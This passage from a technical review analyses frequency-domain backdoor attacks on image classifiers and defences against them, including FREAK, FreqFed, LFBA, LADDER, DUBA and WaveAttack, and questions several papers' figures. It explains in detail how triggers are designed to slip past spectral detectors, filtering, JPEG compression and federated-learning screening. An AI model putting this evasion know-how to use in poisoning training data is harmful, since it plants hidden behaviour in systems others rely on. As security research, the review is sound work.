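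The WaNet backdoor may also not have worked. Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues chose settings that gave the three frequency attacks a success rate above 95%, but reported no success rates for the four pixel-space attacks. Huang and colleagues had found the original warp too weak for an attacker who only poisons data. If the network never learned the trigger, its sensitivity to warped images would be normal.

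The DCT detector of Zeng and colleagues caught 96.30% of blended images on CIFAR-10, 99.43% on traffic signs and 100% on face photographs. The data sets and blending recipes differ from those in the FREAK tests, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real difference between the methods. The DCT detector examines the image itself, so it can pick up sharp outlines that blending adds. FREAK examines which frequencies the network relies on, and the network recognises the blended picture by its broad shapes.

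A detector that inspects only images has to learn in advance what a suspicious spectrum looks like, and this knowledge may not carry over to a new trigger. When the linear detector in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* was trained on a different attack, its balanced accuracy on the reworked FTrojan was only 52.5%. FREAK instead learns what is normal for a particular network, so it doesn't need examples of triggers.

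A defender could run both detectors and reject an image if either flags it. The combined false-positive rate would be at most the sum of the two detectors' rates. The pair would probably still miss a smooth warp, since the DCT detector also did poorly on WaNet's original version.

An attacker who knows about FREAK can evade it by using a blended trigger. An attacker who controls training could also penalise the network whenever the frequency maps of poisoned images differ from those of clean ones. Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues did not test FREAK against such a network, and independent tests are hard to find.

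### The stripes of SIG

Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues suggest that FREAK catches SIG because its sine wave has a high frequency. The original attack doesn't fit this. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, define the stripes as

$$v(i,j)=\Delta\sin(2\pi jf/m),$$

where $j$ is the column, $m$ the width of the image, $\Delta$ the strength and $f$ the number of cycles across the image. On traffic signs 32 pixels wide they used $f=6$, which is 38% of the 16-cycle maximum for that width.

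On a 224-pixel ImageNet photograph, six cycles are only 5% of the maximum of 112. The stripes then repeat every 37 pixels, which is clearly a low frequency. If Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues kept the original spacing of about five pixels, the image would have 42 cycles, again 38% of the maximum. They don't give their SIG settings, so they may have used more closely spaced stripes, but the usual trigger is not high-frequency.

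A better explanation may be that the stripes all run in one direction. A network that has learned to recognise them should become sensitive to a group of neighbouring frequencies on one axis of the map, because its small filters cannot separate frequencies close together. This would move many marked frequencies towards one place, a shift that the Wasserstein distance measures even if that place is not at the high end. Sensitivity to neighbouring frequencies would also explain how FTrojan's trigger, with only two cosine patterns, changes a map of 5,000 marked frequencies enough for FREAK to detect it every time.

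### How reliable the figures are

Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues give two poisoning rates for the same experiments, 5% where they describe the setup and 10% where they describe the frequency attacks. The published workshop version of *Don't FREAK Out* has the same contradiction.

The size of the test is also unclear. The paper describes 5,000 poisoned and 5,000 clean images. Any share of 5,000 images is a multiple of 0.02%, so its second decimal must be even, but nine of the 14 rates in the first table end in an odd digit. Several rates match a test of 256 images instead. For example, six poisoned and five clean images out of 256 would give exactly the WaNet figures. With so few clean images, a measured false-positive rate of 1.95% is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.6% to 4.5%.

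The FTrojan settings are also inconsistent. The listed positions, (111,111) and (223,224), imply that the trigger covered the whole photograph as one block, whereas Wang and colleagues divided it into 49 blocks. At the listed magnitude of 30, the typical change would be about 0.3 levels per pixel, but the reported PSNR implies 1.5.

The number of clean images had little effect. Using 64 or 256 images for the reference instead of 32 hardly changed the results, and reducing the other clean set from 128 to 64 lowered detection of FIBA by less than four points. The effect of $k$ was less regular. With FTrojan, the false-positive rate was 3.90% at $k=2{,}500$, 1.39% at the default of 5,000 and 2.73% at 7,500. Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues say that a larger $k$ lowers false positives, but these rates fit that claim only if the default is left out. The default may simply be the value that worked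 best on these attacks.

### Repairing images instead of rejecting them

In an appendix, Hammoud, Bibi and colleagues also tried to remove the trigger by setting the amplitudes at the most sensitive frequencies to zero and having a second network fill in plausible values. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate on CIFAR-10.

| | FIBA | FTrojan | Sensitivity-based |
|---|---|---|---|
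| No defence | 92.5% / 96.5% | 92.8% / 100% | 94.4% / 100% |
| JPEG compression | 83.8% / 92.9% | 85.1% / 0% | 86.9% / 0% |
| Refilling 25% of frequencies | 90.0% / 14.6% | 91.1% / 0.9% | 93.5% / 7.0% |
| Refilling 50% of frequencies | 87.1% / 5.6% | 89.2% / 0.7% | 92.3% / 5.6% |

Refilling was the only defence they tried that both nearly removed FIBA's backdoor and kept clean accuracy above 85%. However, every attack success rate they report for JPEG and the other comparison methods is a multiple of 1/14, which suggests they tested those methods on only 14 triggered images. Refilling also did much worse on ImageNet's larger images.

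### FreqFed: frequencies in the weights

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, each train a copy of a shared network on their own data and send the new weights to a server, which averages them. The server never receives the training images, so it cannot check their spectra. *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023) applies the DCT to the weights instead.

The server arranges each client's weights as a square matrix, converts it to frequency coefficients and keeps only the low-frequency corner, about an eighth of them. It measures the angle between every pair of clients' coefficients (the cosine distance) and groups similar clients with the HDBSCAN clustering method. It then averages the weights of the largest group and discards the rest. The method assumes that attackers control fewer than half of the clients, because otherwise their group can become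 the largest.

"Low frequency" means something different for weights than for images. Neighbouring pixels show neighbouring parts of a scene, but the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so a slow change across a weight matrix has no similar interpretation. Fereidooni and colleagues justify the low-frequency corner partly by spectral bias, which describes the function from inputs to outputs, not the weights. Comparing clients' weights is still meaningful because all clients start each round from the same weights. For the CIFAR-10 network, an eighth of the coefficients is about 340,000 numbers, and even a random selection of that size would roughly preserve the angles between clients, so the method's success may come mostly from the clustering.

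On CIFAR-10 with 30% of clients malicious, FreqFed reduced the success rate of a pixel trigger from 100% to 0% and kept clean accuracy at 91.9%. It also reduced the success rate of a frequency trigger by Wang and colleagues, apparently FTrojan, from more than 96% to 0%.

Fereidooni and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Some added a term to the training loss that kept their low-frequency coefficients close to those of honest clients, and FreqFed still rejected them. Others replaced their low-frequency coefficients with honest ones after every pass through the data. This reduced the attack success rate to 0% even without a defence, so the test provides little evidence about how well FreqFed works.

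Fereidooni and colleagues found that FreqFed stopped a distributed attack, in which each malicious client plants one part of the trigger. Other researchers have had less success with it. In *TrojanDam* (2025), FreqFed at first caught more than 90% of the poisoned updates from such an attack, but by round 600 the backdoor worked about 40% of the time. Each poisoned update that gets through moves the shared network towards the backdoor, which makes later poisoned updates look less unusual.

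*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2025) reports that an attack called BackPGD, which keeps its updates close to those of honest clients, misled FreqFed for most of the first 180 rounds. In another 300-round test, FreqFed rejected every malicious update in all but one round, when it accepted all three malicious updates and rejected every honest one. Any method that keeps only the largest group has this risk.

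FreqFed also cannot help if honest clients have unknowingly collected poisoned data, because every client's weights may then carry the backdoor. *ProtegoFed*, by Zhao and colleagues, handles this case by examining the gradients of individual training texts. Zhao and colleagues first tested GraCeFul, an earlier method of this type, with ten clients that each had 10% poisoned data. It found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned texts, and the backdoor still worked 22% to 92% of the time. Each client had too few texts for the clusters to separate cleanly, so ProtegoFed combines information from all the clients.

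The buyer of a single finished network has no other clients' networks to compare it with. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes ways to look for backdoors in one network's weights, including linear analysis and measuring the curvature of the loss around the weights, neither of which needs a frequency transform.

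## LFBA: a search confined to low frequencies

FREAK needs access to the trained network. A defender without that access can blur or compress every image to try to destroy the trigger. This works against FTrojan, which uses middle and high frequencies. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm*, a 2024 preprint by Qiao, Liu, Wang and Liang, describes LFBA, an attack meant to survive such processing and leave no mark in the spectrum. As with FTrojan, the attacker can only poison the training data. The attacker uses a search to choose three low DCT coefficients and how much to change them.

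### Three coefficients and a penalty

The attacker applies the DCT to an image $x$, adds the amounts $\delta_1,\delta_2,\delta_3$ at the positions $\nu_1,\nu_2,\nu_3$, and transforms the result back to get the poisoned image $T(x)$. The attacker makes the same three changes to every image. The positions must lie in the top left 18.3% of the spectrum, a share Qiao and colleagues took from earlier work on low-frequency perturbations.

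If this region is a square, it covers 43% of each axis, or positions 0 to about 13 in a CIFAR-10 image. That is a broad definition of "low", since FTrojan's middle frequency, (15,15), lies just outside it. A filter with weights ¼, ½, ¼ in both directions keeps 30% of the amplitude at (15,15) and 42% at (13,13), but an average of 76% across all positions in the square.

A limit $\epsilon$ caps each change. With pixel values between 0 and 1, it is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, which corresponds to 127.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Within these limits the search looks for the trigger that minimises

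$$\sum_x L\big(f_s(T(x)),t\big)+\big\lVert \mathrm{DCT}\big(T(x)-x\big)\big\rVert_2 .$$

The first term is the loss of a substitute network $f_s$ on triggered images, which falls as $f_s$ assigns the target label $t$ to more of them. The second is the distance between the clean and poisoned spectra.

Qiao and colleagues call the second term a penalty for "dual-space stealthiness" because it is meant to keep the trigger faint in both pixels and frequencies. As they note, the pixel and frequency distances are equal, so the penalty measures the same thing as PSNR. It penalizes a change of 29 equally at a low-frequency position, where photographs vary a lot, and in the nearly empty high-frequency corner, where a detector would pick it up. LFBA's protection against spectral inspection therefore comes from the 18.3% limit and the trigger's small size.

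### Simulated annealing or random search

The attacker cannot test triggers on the victim's network, so the search scores them on a partly trained substitute. For each candidate, the attacker poisons images, trains the substitute on them for a few passes and computes the two terms above. The search does not require a gradient with respect to the trigger.

Qiao and colleagues call the search simulated annealing. The standard form of that method makes small changes to the current solution and always accepts an improvement. It accepts a solution that is worse by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where the temperature $T$ falls over time. At $T=1$ it accepts a solution that is worse by 0.5 about 61% of the time, and at $T=0.1$ less than 1% of the time. Accepting worse solutions early helps the search escape mediocre ones.

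The algorithm printed in the preprint is instead a random search. In each round it draws new positions and amounts at random, without starting from the current trigger, and keeps them only if they beat the best so far. The temperature falls from round to round but only determines when the search stops. The printed comparison keeps the trigger with the higher score, which must be a misprint, because the aim is to minimise the score. The running text describes generating an "offspring" trigger, so the program may vary the current one, but in that version too a worse trigger never replaces a better one.

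The abstract of the version published in February 2025 still describes the method as simulated annealing, "a form of evolutionary algorithm". The printed algorithm may differ from the code used in the experiments, which Qiao and Liu (2025) released as *Code for the publication "Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm"*.

Random search can be good enough here, because 59 independent draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of all possible triggers. The PSNR reported for CIFAR-10 implies that the chosen changes were typically about 29 on the scale of 0 to 255, assuming the same three changes in each colour channel. About one uniform random draw in 32 would be that small overall, so a few dozen draws would probably include one.

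A more serious problem with the scoring is that the algorithm, as printed, trains the substitute only on poisoned images, all of which carry the target label. A network can do well by giving every image that label, in which case its loss depends little on the trigger. Either the actual program mixed in clean images, or most low-frequency triggers of this size work and the score hardly mattered. Qiao and colleagues did not test how much the search contributes by comparing its triggers with randomly chosen ones from the same region.

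### Attack results

Qiao and colleagues poisoned 5% of each training set. For CelebA, a collection of face photographs, they combined three yes-or-no attributes (heavy makeup, a slightly open mouth and a smile) into eight classes.

| | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, no poisoning | 99.41% | 98.55% | 93.14% | 54.60% | 79.20% |
| Clean accuracy, LFBA | 99.39% | 98.42% | 92.91% | 53.64% | 78.79% |
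| Attack success, LFBA | 99.72% | 99.97% | 99.88% | 99.90% | 99.91% |
| PSNR, LFBA | – | 43.71 | 44.31 | 43.54 | 46.27 |
| PSNR, FTrojan | – | 41.11 | 41.16 | 42.28 | 42.25 |

LFBA barely differs from FTrojan in success rate, since FTrojan also reached at least 99.2% on all five data sets. LFBA does better on image quality, with a PSNR one to four decibels higher, and on clean accuracy, where it loses 0.35 points on average compared with about 1.3 for FTrojan.

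The trigger needs a fair number of poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Its success rate was above 86% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% but only around 20% at 0.1%, a rate at which Wang and colleagues had reported high success for FTrojan. On traffic signs, it was still about 80% at 0.1%. Success also depends on the trigger's strength. When each change was capped at 0.1, traffic-sign triggers that changed one coefficient succeeded 77% of the time, and those that changed four succeeded 92.8% of the time. With a cap of 0.01, success fell below 20%.

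The standard defences failed against LFBA much as they had against FTrojan. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index below 2 on every data set, and STRIP's entropy scores for clean and triggered images overlapped almost completely on CIFAR-10. Fine-pruning never reduced the attack success rate below clean accuracy. The published version adds tests on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence.

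### Filters and JPEG compression

Qiao and colleagues repeated the filter tests from the FTrojan paper and added JPEG compression. They also ran the same search over the whole spectrum to see whether restricting it to low frequencies made a difference. In the table, the columns after the first number give attack success rates. The table doesn't name the data set, but the figures without processing match those for CIFAR-10.

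| Processing | Clean accuracy, LFBA network | LFBA | LFBA, full spectrum | FTrojan | BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Gaussian, 3×3 | 72.2% | 98.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 15.1% |
| Gaussian, 5×5 | 53.5% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 6.9% |
| Wiener, 3×3 | 71.9% | 98.2% | 6.9% | 10.5% | 96.0% |
| Wiener, 5×5 | 52.0% | 95.7% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 90.8% |
| BM3D, σ = 0.5 | 88.3% | 99.1% | 13.6% | 15.8% | 98.4% |
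| BM3D, σ = 1.0 | 86.7% | 98.0% | 18.7% | 19.3% | 94.1% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 82.7% | 89.8% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 97.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 76.2% | 75.9% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 92.6% |
| Average over the eight | – | 94.06% | 9.04% | 9.83% | 73.97% |

The LFBA filtering test has a rough control, FTrojan, which Yue and colleagues' test lacks. After the 5×5 Gaussian filter, only 3.3% of FTrojan's images got the target label, so blurring alone does not explain why 97.3% of LFBA's did.

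The full-spectrum variant did as badly as FTrojan, so LFBA's robustness comes from the restriction to low frequencies, not from the search itself. The full-spectrum search probably did badly because its score includes no filter test and its penalty favours small triggers. Rao and colleagues found that high-frequency triggers can be much weaker and still work, so a search that favours small changes will tend to move towards high frequencies unless it is restricted.

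Wang and colleagues included a middle frequency in FTrojan so that it would survive blurring, but in their tests, filtering the training images cut its success on CIFAR-10 to between 6% and 26%. Qiao and colleagues filtered the test images instead and found even lower success with the Gaussian filters. Their two BM3D figures for FTrojan match Wang and colleagues' to one decimal place. Two different experiments are unlikely to agree that closely, so Qiao and colleagues may have taken these figures from the earlier paper. Leaving them out would lower FTrojan's average from 9.8% to 7.2%.

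BM3D looked like a usable defence against FTrojan but has almost no effect against LFBA. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a similar pattern for its pixel-alternating trigger and concludes that such defences mainly exploit the default trigger's frequency and do not fix the underlying vulnerability.

JPEG compression works better against LFBA than any of the filters, probably because of how it rounds. JPEG divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks, applies the DCT to each and rounds every coefficient to a multiple of a step size. At quality 50, the standard steps for brightness are about 10 to 16 at the lowest frequencies and around 100 at the highest. A change of 29 in the spectrum of a whole CIFAR-10 image spreads over 16 blocks and leaves roughly 7 in each, which is less than one step, so rounding can remove it.

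With a step of 14, adding 7 to a large coefficient moves it to the next multiple about half the time and otherwise has no effect, so the trigger survives on average but becomes noisy. At quality 90 the steps are about a fifth as large, and most of the change is preserved. FTrojan's changes in the colour channels are also about 7 per block, but the steps there are about 100 at quality 50 and 20 at quality 90. The coefficients in those channels are usually close to zero, so they still round to zero after 7 is added.

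The BadNets patch survived JPEG better than LFBA did, and it also survived Wiener filtering and BM3D. Only Gaussian blurring removed it. LFBA's higher average thus depends on which processing the test includes. At JPEG quality 90, the clean accuracy of the network with the LFBA backdoor fell to 82.7%, while the other three networks stayed at about 89%. Qiao and colleagues don't comment on this drop, and it may be chance variation in a single training run.

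### One image and ten thousand images

Qiao and colleagues conclude that frequency inspection cannot detect LFBA. Their evidence is that LFBA's averaged heatmap looks smooth, like that of clean images, while the same comparison showed two spikes for FTrojan and a colour shift for FIBA. They report no detection rate, although they say they follow the inspection method of Zeng and colleagues, who trained a detector and measured its detection rate.

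The simplified calculation below shows what such a detector would face. It assumes bell curves centred on zero, and its two natural spreads are invented for illustration.

| Illustrative coefficient | Low frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across clean images | 150 | 10 |
| Change made by the trigger | 29 | 29 |
| Triggered images flagged, at a 5% false-positive rate | 7% | 90% |
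| Shift in the mean of 10,000 images, in standard errors | 19 | 290 |

At the low frequency, a detector that uses this coefficient from a single image does barely better than chance, but the shift is clear in the mean over 10,000 images.

Whether a heatmap shows the shift depends on whether it averages signed or absolute values. In this example, the low-frequency coefficient's signed mean moves from 0 to 29, while its absolute mean moves only from about 120 to 122, too small a change to see on a colour scale. The high-frequency coefficient would stand out either way, since its mean absolute value would rise from 8 to 29. A heatmap of absolute values can therefore look smooth even when a signed average would reveal a shift.

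To detect LFBA's trigger, a defender needs clean images of the target class for comparison, because low-frequency means differ between classes even without an attack. Pictures of horses, the target class here, often have pale sky above darker ground, which shifts the coefficients for slow vertical change. With a third of the class poisoned, as in the FTrojan example, the class mean would move by about 10. To recognise that shift at three standard errors, the defender would need about 2,800 trustworthy pictures of horses, more than half of the 5,000 in the training set. The defender can detect FTrojan's spikes without such a reference, because the mean of a high-frequency coefficient is close to zero for every class.

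The table also has a limit, because each triggered image must contain enough information to reveal the trigger even though no single coefficient does. LFBA's network gave the target label to 99.88% of triggered images while losing only 0.23 points of clean accuracy, so it could almost always tell triggered images from clean ones. This is probably possible because real photographs don't follow independent bell curves. A ripple of one or two levels looks unusual across a flat patch of sky but would disappear in grass. The network learned to recognise the trigger from thousands of labelled examples, which a defender doesn't have. Zeng and colleagues' results with their smooth trigger suggest that a detector trained on similar triggers might do reasonably well, but Qiao and colleagues did not try it.

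Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) repeat the stronger claim in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. They describe low-frequency triggers as "almost visually imperceptible" and say that hiding the trigger in both pixels and spectrum is a particular problem for defences based on filtering or on visualising the trigger. They make this claim in their literature review and cite only the LFBA preprint for it, so it is not independent evidence. They also say the change is in the Fourier spectrum, whereas LFBA uses the DCT.

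TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished networks, and its early work did not cover searching data sets for poisoned images. Reese and colleagues say that trigger inversion, which works backwards from a network to the pattern that activates its backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Neural Cleanse, an early method of this kind, missed LFBA when it looked for a small patch of pixels, but a defender could search for a small set of DCT coefficients instead. LFBA's trigger should be much easier to find that way, because it consists of only three positions.

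### LADDER: several objectives without weights

LFBA adds its loss and its penalty without a weight to balance them, so the balance depends on incidental choices, such as whether the program sums or averages the losses over all images. Four of the LFBA researchers made this problem the starting point of their next attack, *LADDER*.

The LFBA paper first tested how much the weighting between attack success and small trigger size matters. On CIFAR-10, it optimised an ordinary pixel trigger for a weighted sum of the two, ten times for each weight. Most weights gave triggers that were either too visible or too ineffective. Nearly all of the change from one to the other happened as the weight on attack success went from 0.4 to 0.5, and at 0.45 the results varied widely between runs. An attacker who can't test on the victim's network therefore has little chance of picking the right value.

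LADDER scores each trigger separately on the loss of a substitute network, the size of the trigger, and how far its positions lie from zero frequency. One trigger dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose trigger A has a loss of 0.02 and a size of 0.3, B has 0.05 and 0.2, and C has 0.06 and 0.3, all with the same positions. A and B both dominate C, but neither dominates the other, so the search discards C first.

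The search uses a standard evolutionary algorithm. It maintains a population of triggers, exchanges coefficients between pairs of them, randomly alters some positions and amounts, and keeps the triggers that the fewest others dominate. The attacker sets a preferred range, such as an attack success rate above 90% with a total size below 0.4. On CIFAR-10, that size corresponds to a PSNR of about 42.8 decibels. When the algorithm has more undominated triggers than it can keep, it keeps those closest to this range. To evaluate each candidate, the attacker trains the substitute network for 20 passes through a subset of the training data, then restores its original weights.

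*LADDER* reports an attack success rate of at least 99% on five data sets and an average of 90.23% after image processing. That average covers different operations from LFBA's 94.06%, including brightness changes, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which attack is more robust.

The claim that LADDER is 8.45 times as stealthy in the spectrum as earlier attacks needs the same caution as LFBA's heatmaps. It compares the sizes of the changes, which are the same whether measured in pixels or in frequencies, and ignores where in the spectrum the changes lie. A smaller change is harder to detect only if everything else is equal. The slope test in LADDER's appendix, which did little better than chance on single images with this trigger, is more direct evidence of stealth in the spectrum.

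### A trigger made of missing detail

In *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2023; a different Liu from those behind fine-pruning and LADDER) poison an image by passing it through a low-pass filter and relabeling it, without adding anything to it. The network learns to associate missing fine detail with the target class. The researchers report success on four data sets with as little as 1% of the training set poisoned.

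This leaves too little high-frequency content, whereas the DCT detector is trained to notice too much. The detector should therefore rate filtered images as unusually clean, as it apparently did with WaNet's warp. A defender could also flag images with too little high-frequency content. For example, a filter with weights ¼, ½, ¼ in both directions leaves 2% of the amplitude at (24,24). A coefficient there that is typically 10 would fall to 0.2, which is less than the error from rounding pixels to whole numbers. But photographs that are out of focus, heavily compressed or enlarged from a small original also lack high frequencies, so this test would produce many false alarms.

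Ordinary blurry photographs could also set off the backdoor by accident, and a victim might notice that they keep getting the same label. Liu and colleagues added a "precision mode", in which only a particular strength of filtering activates the backdoor.

Blurring could backfire as a defence here, because a victim who smooths every incoming image, as in the tests of FTrojan and LFBA, would apply the trigger to every image if the filter were as strong as the attacker's. Adding faint random noise might work better, because it puts energy back into the frequencies that the attacker removed and makes filtered and unfiltered images more alike.

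## Triggers matched to the spectrum of clean images

LFBA keeps its trigger out of the high frequencies. The four attacks in this section use finer detail and are designed to keep poisoned images close to clean ones in other ways, such as copying the clean image's amplitudes or making the change extremely faint. Three of the four use wavelets.

### Wavelets

The discrete wavelet transform splits an image into one coarse copy, at half the width and height, and three detail images of the same reduced size. *FRIB* (2022), a backdoor attack that borrows a watermarking technique, describes the detail images as horizontal, vertical and diagonal. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, takes neighbouring pixels in pairs. The coarse copy holds each pair's sum divided by $\sqrt2$, and the detail holds the difference divided by $\sqrt2$. For the row 10, 20, …, 80, the coarse values are 21.2, 49.5,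 77.8 and 106.1, and every detail value is 7.1. Raising the fourth pixel from 40 to 80 changes the second coarse value to 77.8 and the second detail value to 35.4 but leaves the other six values unchanged, whereas the same edit changed all eight DCT coefficients. A wavelet coefficient therefore records where a detail is as well as how fine it is. The transform is reversible, and repeating it on the coarse copy separates out coarser and coarser detail.

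*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022) describes an early wavelet attack that blends only the coarse part of a trigger picture into satellite and aerial images, much as FIBA blends low-frequency amplitudes. The later attacks use the detail images instead.

### DUBA: borrowing the clean image's amplitudes

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor*, designed DUBA to stay hidden both in the picture and in its spectrum. (This is a different Gao from the one behind STRIP.) The attacker can alter some of the training images but has no access to the network or its training. To poison an image, the attacker does the following:

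1. Apply the wavelet transform to the clean image three times, each time to the latest coarse copy. Mix the fine detail of a trigger picture, a dog's ear, into the second and third sets of detail images, and reverse the transforms.
2. Take the DFT of the result and of the clean image. Combine the phases of the first with the amplitudes of the second.
3. Blend the outcome with the clean image, using the DCT.
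4. Undo the change at randomly chosen pixels and wherever the clean image is nearly black or nearly white, because the trigger shows most there.

Step 1 doesn't change the finest detail, although Gao and colleagues call the trigger high-frequency. In a CIFAR-10 image, the trigger consists mostly of patterns that repeat every 4 to 16 pixels. These lie in the low and middle frequencies of the DCT heatmap, far from the high-frequency corner where triggers made in pixel space leave excess energy.

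In step 2, DUBA keeps the clean image's amplitudes and changes its phases, the reverse of FIBA. Apart from rounding and clipping, the DFT amplitudes now match the clean image's. The DCT spectrum still differs because DCT coefficients also depend on the phases. When Gao and colleagues stopped at this point, faint lines remained visible in the pictures, and a version of Zeng and colleagues' DCT detector caught about 65% of the poisoned images.

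Step 3 is simpler than it looks. Gao and colleagues point out that mixing two images after one DCT gives the same result as mixing their pixels, because the transform is linear. They therefore apply the DCT twice, which they expect to mix the images more deeply. Two linear transforms in a row are still linear, though. If $P$ is the image after step 2, $x$ the clean image and $\lambda$ the mixing weight, their formulas reduce to

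$$P'=\lambda^2P+(1-\lambda^2)\,x.$$

At their setting of $\lambda=0.7$, the result is an ordinary blend of 49% poisoned and 51% clean image. Blending roughly halves the change to the clean image, which raises the PSNR by 6.2 decibels and could explain all of the improvement they saw from the DCT step.

The blend also undoes part of the match from step 2. At each frequency it adds two waves with the same amplitude and different phases, so they partly cancel. With a phase difference of $\phi$ and $w=\lambda^2$, the amplitude changes by a factor of

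$$\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2+2w(1-w)\cos\phi}.$$

A phase difference of 20° lowers the amplitude by 1.5%, and one of 60° by 13%. The factor is never above 1, so the image has slightly too little energy wherever the trigger has shifted the phases. A detector trained to detect excess energy would miss this. The masking in step 4 probably adds a little energy back, because it cuts the trigger off abruptly at some pixels.

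### Attack success and image quality

Gao and colleagues tested DUBA on CIFAR-10, traffic signs, 100 classes of ImageNet and a set of facial expressions, using three network designs for each. In the 2023 preprint, the attack success rate ranged from 98.96% to 99.98%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.73 percentage points.

| | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
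| PSNR, DUBA | 37.98 | 36.01 | 36.22 | 36.14 |
| PSNR, FIBA | 29.46 | 30.17 | 30.56 | 33.46 |
| PSNR, WaNet | 33.98 | 30.51 | 29.65 | 31.26 |

A PSNR of 36 to 38 decibels means a typical change of three to four levels per pixel. DUBA has a higher PSNR than the other attacks Gao and colleagues compared, but they left out FTrojan, which reached 40.9 decibels on CIFAR-10 in the tests in its own paper.

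These success rates are too close together to rank the attacks. In the version published in 2024, Gao and colleagues report lower rates than in the preprint for the BadNets patch in eight of twelve tests, by up to 0.73 points, and a higher rate for DUBA in one test. On ImageNet, the patch beat DUBA on all three networks in the preprint but on only two in the published version.

### A weak trigger in training, a strong one in the attack

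DUBA uses two strengths of trigger. Training images get a weak one, with a mixing ratio of 0.4 and more of the trigger masked out, so that anyone inspecting the data set has less to find. At test time the ratio is 0.6. (The printed formula applies the ratio to the clean image's detail, which would make the training trigger the stronger one. The rest of the paper treats the ratio as the trigger's share, so the formula probably has the two weights the wrong way round.)

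| Ratio in training | Ratio in attack | Attack success rate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 85.62% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 87.92% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 99.98% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 99.99% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 99.22% |

Trigger strength matters more in training than in the attack. Tripling the attack ratio after weak training gained 2.3 points, while doubling the training ratio gained 12. A stronger attack trigger therefore cannot make up for a training trigger that the network has barely learned. Gao and colleagues did not test a ratio of 0.4 in both phases, so it is unclear how much using different strengths contributes at their chosen settings.

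### How closely the spectra match

Gao and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that DUBA is hidden in the spectrum. One is a set of pictures of the difference between clean and poisoned spectra, which are almost black for DUBA but show visible marks for the other attacks. If the pictures show DFT amplitudes, as the description of the method suggests, they compare the one quantity that step 2 copies from the clean image.

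The other is the DCT detector, which they did not train on DUBA. It flagged 49.96% of DUBA's images, compared with 91.72% for BadNets, 96.41% for blends, 68.95% for WaNet and 58.2% for FIBA. Gao and colleagues conclude that DUBA bypasses the detector because the rate is below 50%. This would follow if the detector also flagged about half of clean images, but they give no false-positive rate. At the 2.3% rate implied by Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the detector would have flagged DUBA's images about 22 times as often as clean ones. The WaNet figure suggests that the false-positive rate was higher than 2.3%. Other researchers found that the detector did little better than chance on WaNet's original warp, so if it flags 69% of warped images, it probably flags many clean ones too.

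The defences based on inspecting the network also did poorly. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 1.22, against 0.76 for a clean network, and fine-pruning began to weaken the backdoor only after removing about 96% of the neurons.

### WaveAttack: a learned residual in the finest band

Xia, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *WaveAttack*, put the trigger in the finest diagonal detail, known as HH, which is one of the three finest bands that DUBA leaves alone. They added the same noise to each of the four bands in turn and found it hardest to see there. A small neural network, the generator, takes an image's HH band and produces a faint pattern, or residual, to add to it:

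$$HH'=HH+\alpha\,g(HH).$$

The generator $g$ and the classifier train together on a loss that favors correct labels on clean images, the target label on poisoned images, and a small residual. Because the generator takes the image as input, each image gets its own trigger.

The attacker controls the whole training run and also uses this control to hide the backdoor in the classifier's internal features. Some images with the trigger keep their correct labels during training, which forces the network to use the rest of the image as well as the trigger. The features of poisoned images therefore mix with those of clean ones instead of forming a separate cluster. At test time, the attacker raises $\alpha$ from 1 to 100, which makes the trigger strong enough to determine the label.

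In the 2024 conference version, Xia and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% on four data sets. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.55%, compared with 94.59% without an attack. They describe the influence of the wavelet as limited, although the success rate on CIFAR-100 fell from 100% to 80.43% when they tried a different one.

The PSNR on CIFAR-10 is 47.49 decibels, a typical change of about 1.1 levels per pixel. It is unclear from the main text whether this applies to training images or attack images. The trigger is 100 times stronger in attack images, which lowers their PSNR by 40 decibels. If the figure describes training images, an attack image would change by about 108 levels per pixel and would be badly damaged. If it describes attack images, the trigger in training is about 0.01 levels per pixel, which rounding to whole numbers would erase. The second reading is more plausible,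 and it would mean that the attack works only for someone who can feed unrounded images into training.

Xia and colleagues ran an existing frequency detector, which flagged 5.71% of WaveAttack's images, compared with 78.11% for FTrojan, 100% for BadNets and 0.12% for WaNet. They don't give the false-positive rate in the main text. WaveAttack's change of about one level per pixel may be too faint for the detector to flag most of the images, even though HH is close to the corner of the spectrum that such detectors use.

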